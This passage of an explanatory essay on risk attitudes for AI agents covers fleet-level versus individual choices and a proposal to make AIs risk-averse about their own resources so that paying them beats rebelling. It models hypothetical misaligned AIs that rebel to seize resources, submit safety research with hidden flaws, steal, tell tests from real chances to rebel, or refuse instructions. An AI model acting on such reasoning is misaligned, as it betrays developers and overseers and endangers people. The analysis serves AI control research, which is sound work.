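Looking at the whole fleet has a further advantage when agents interact. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), which summarises Thoma's argument, points out that a regulator can ask which driving styles are safest when every car uses them. An individual has to take other cars' behaviour as given, so everyone may gain from a common rule. In the rescue and lane examples, the decisions don't affect one another, so a cautious user doesn't have this reason to accept the regulator's choice.

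Thoma finds serious problems with both approaches. If agents follow individual attitudes, more people will almost certainly die, and it seems unfair to blame designers for that total. If agents follow the fleet's interests, users have to live with decisions they would not have made, and companies and governments gain control over matters that individuals used to decide. Thoma argues that a designer still has to choose one perspective, because the two can require different programs.

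### Make the agent cautious about its own resources

All the answers so far concern harm to people or a user's money. In Forethought's essay, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose making AIs risk-averse about the money and computing power the AIs control. An AI with unintended goals may have nothing to lose by rebelling, so they suggest paying it to cooperate.

Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it vast resources and would otherwise leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects to receive a payment of x dollars with probability 51%, because it doesn't fully trust its developer. It has the same CARA utility function as in the training experiments, written here as 1 − exp(−0.01w), which never exceeds 1. It cooperates if

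0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5 × 1

x > 100 × ln(0.51/0.01) ≈ 393.2

An offer of about $394 is enough to make the AI prefer cooperating, however much a successful rebellion would bring. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. If the AI were 90% sure of receiving the money, about $81 would be enough. Forethought recommends paying far more than the minimum, partly to allow for errors and partly because AIs might deserve payment.

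Other risk attitudes would work much less well here. A risk-neutral AI with the same doubts would need to be offered about 98% of what it could win by rebelling to cooperate. One with r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars would need 96%, because its caution doesn't increase with the stakes. An AI that maximized the CVaR of the worst 10% of outcomes would have no reason to cooperate, because that value is zero for both options. The upper limit on utility makes a small payment sufficient, but Majumdar and Pavone's homogeneity axiom rules out such a limit.

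Of the three actions, the AI chooses the long shot when the payoffs are in dollars and the safe action when they are in thousands of dollars. It rejects the hazard at both scales.

This attitude need not affect how the AI treats other people's interests, because the developer can use payments to set how it handles risks to them. Forethought compares such AIs to hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own money but whose bonuses encourage them to be more risk-neutral with the fund's. Suppose an AI runs the rescue centre and earns $100 for each life saved. A 50% chance of $300 is worth only $64 to it, so it chooses a sure $100 at the first accident. If it instead earns $36 for saving one person and $230 for saving three, it values the gamble at $60 and chooses the second accident.

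The utility function would be a poor choice for valuing lives themselves, because it has no lower limit. Forethought warns that an AI with this attitude to human welfare might refuse instructions, or even try to drive humanity extinct, to prevent a tiny chance of something worse. It therefore advises developers not to combine this form of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

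### Objections to the payment proposal

The payments stop working once an AI is more confident of winning than of receiving its pay. If it expects to win with 99% probability and to receive the money with 98%, no sum is large enough. Forethought accepts this limit but replies that weaker AIs will come first, and that an AI can't easily tell a real opportunity to rebel from a test. Developers could pay these earlier AIs to reveal their true goals and help with safety research. More trustworthy offers also raise the chance of success an AI would need before rebelling. If it were certain to receive $800, that chance would have to be above about 99.97%. The reply is reasonable, but the protection is temporary and helps only if developers use the time well.

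A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that if cautious AIs don't attempt rebellions that might fail, people may get no warning before one succeeds. The reply is that an AI that accepts payment to reveal its own misalignment, or that of other AIs, would provide a similar warning without the damage. This requires AIs to trust the offer. Forethought acknowledges that developers control almost everything an AI sees, and that fake offers would make real ones less believable.

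Some of the most valuable work is hard to judge. A misaligned AI could submit safety research that looks sound but contains a hidden flaw, and still be paid. Forethought suggests auditing samples of the work in depth, having another AI criticise it, or paying only when people can evaluate it. Delaying payment by five years would raise the necessary offer from $394 to about $633. The AI also has to believe that good work is more likely to earn the payment than bad work is to either earn it or lead to a successful rebellion. Delayed payment rewards whatever the later evaluators approve, which may not be good work.

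An intelligent AI might also reject such an odd preference on reflection. Forethought argues that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise but isn't inconsistent. The AI maximises an expected utility, so nobody can exploit it with a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. The fleet argument doesn't give it a reason to change either, because an agent with this utility function that rejects each of many independent gambles also rejects all of them together. Consistency alone would therefore not force the AI to give up its preference, though it might do so for other reasons. By contrast, Buchak's theory violates one of the axioms behind the first defence, and most other forms of risk aversion are vulnerable to arguments from repetition.

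Finally, an overly cautious AI may prefer a small, reliable theft to a larger but less certain wage. In Forethought's example, an AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. An AI with the recommended utility function cooperates, but one about seven times as risk-averse would steal. By the same calculation, even the recommended AI would steal at those odds if it could get more than about $70. If the $394 were certain, it would steal only for more than about $465.
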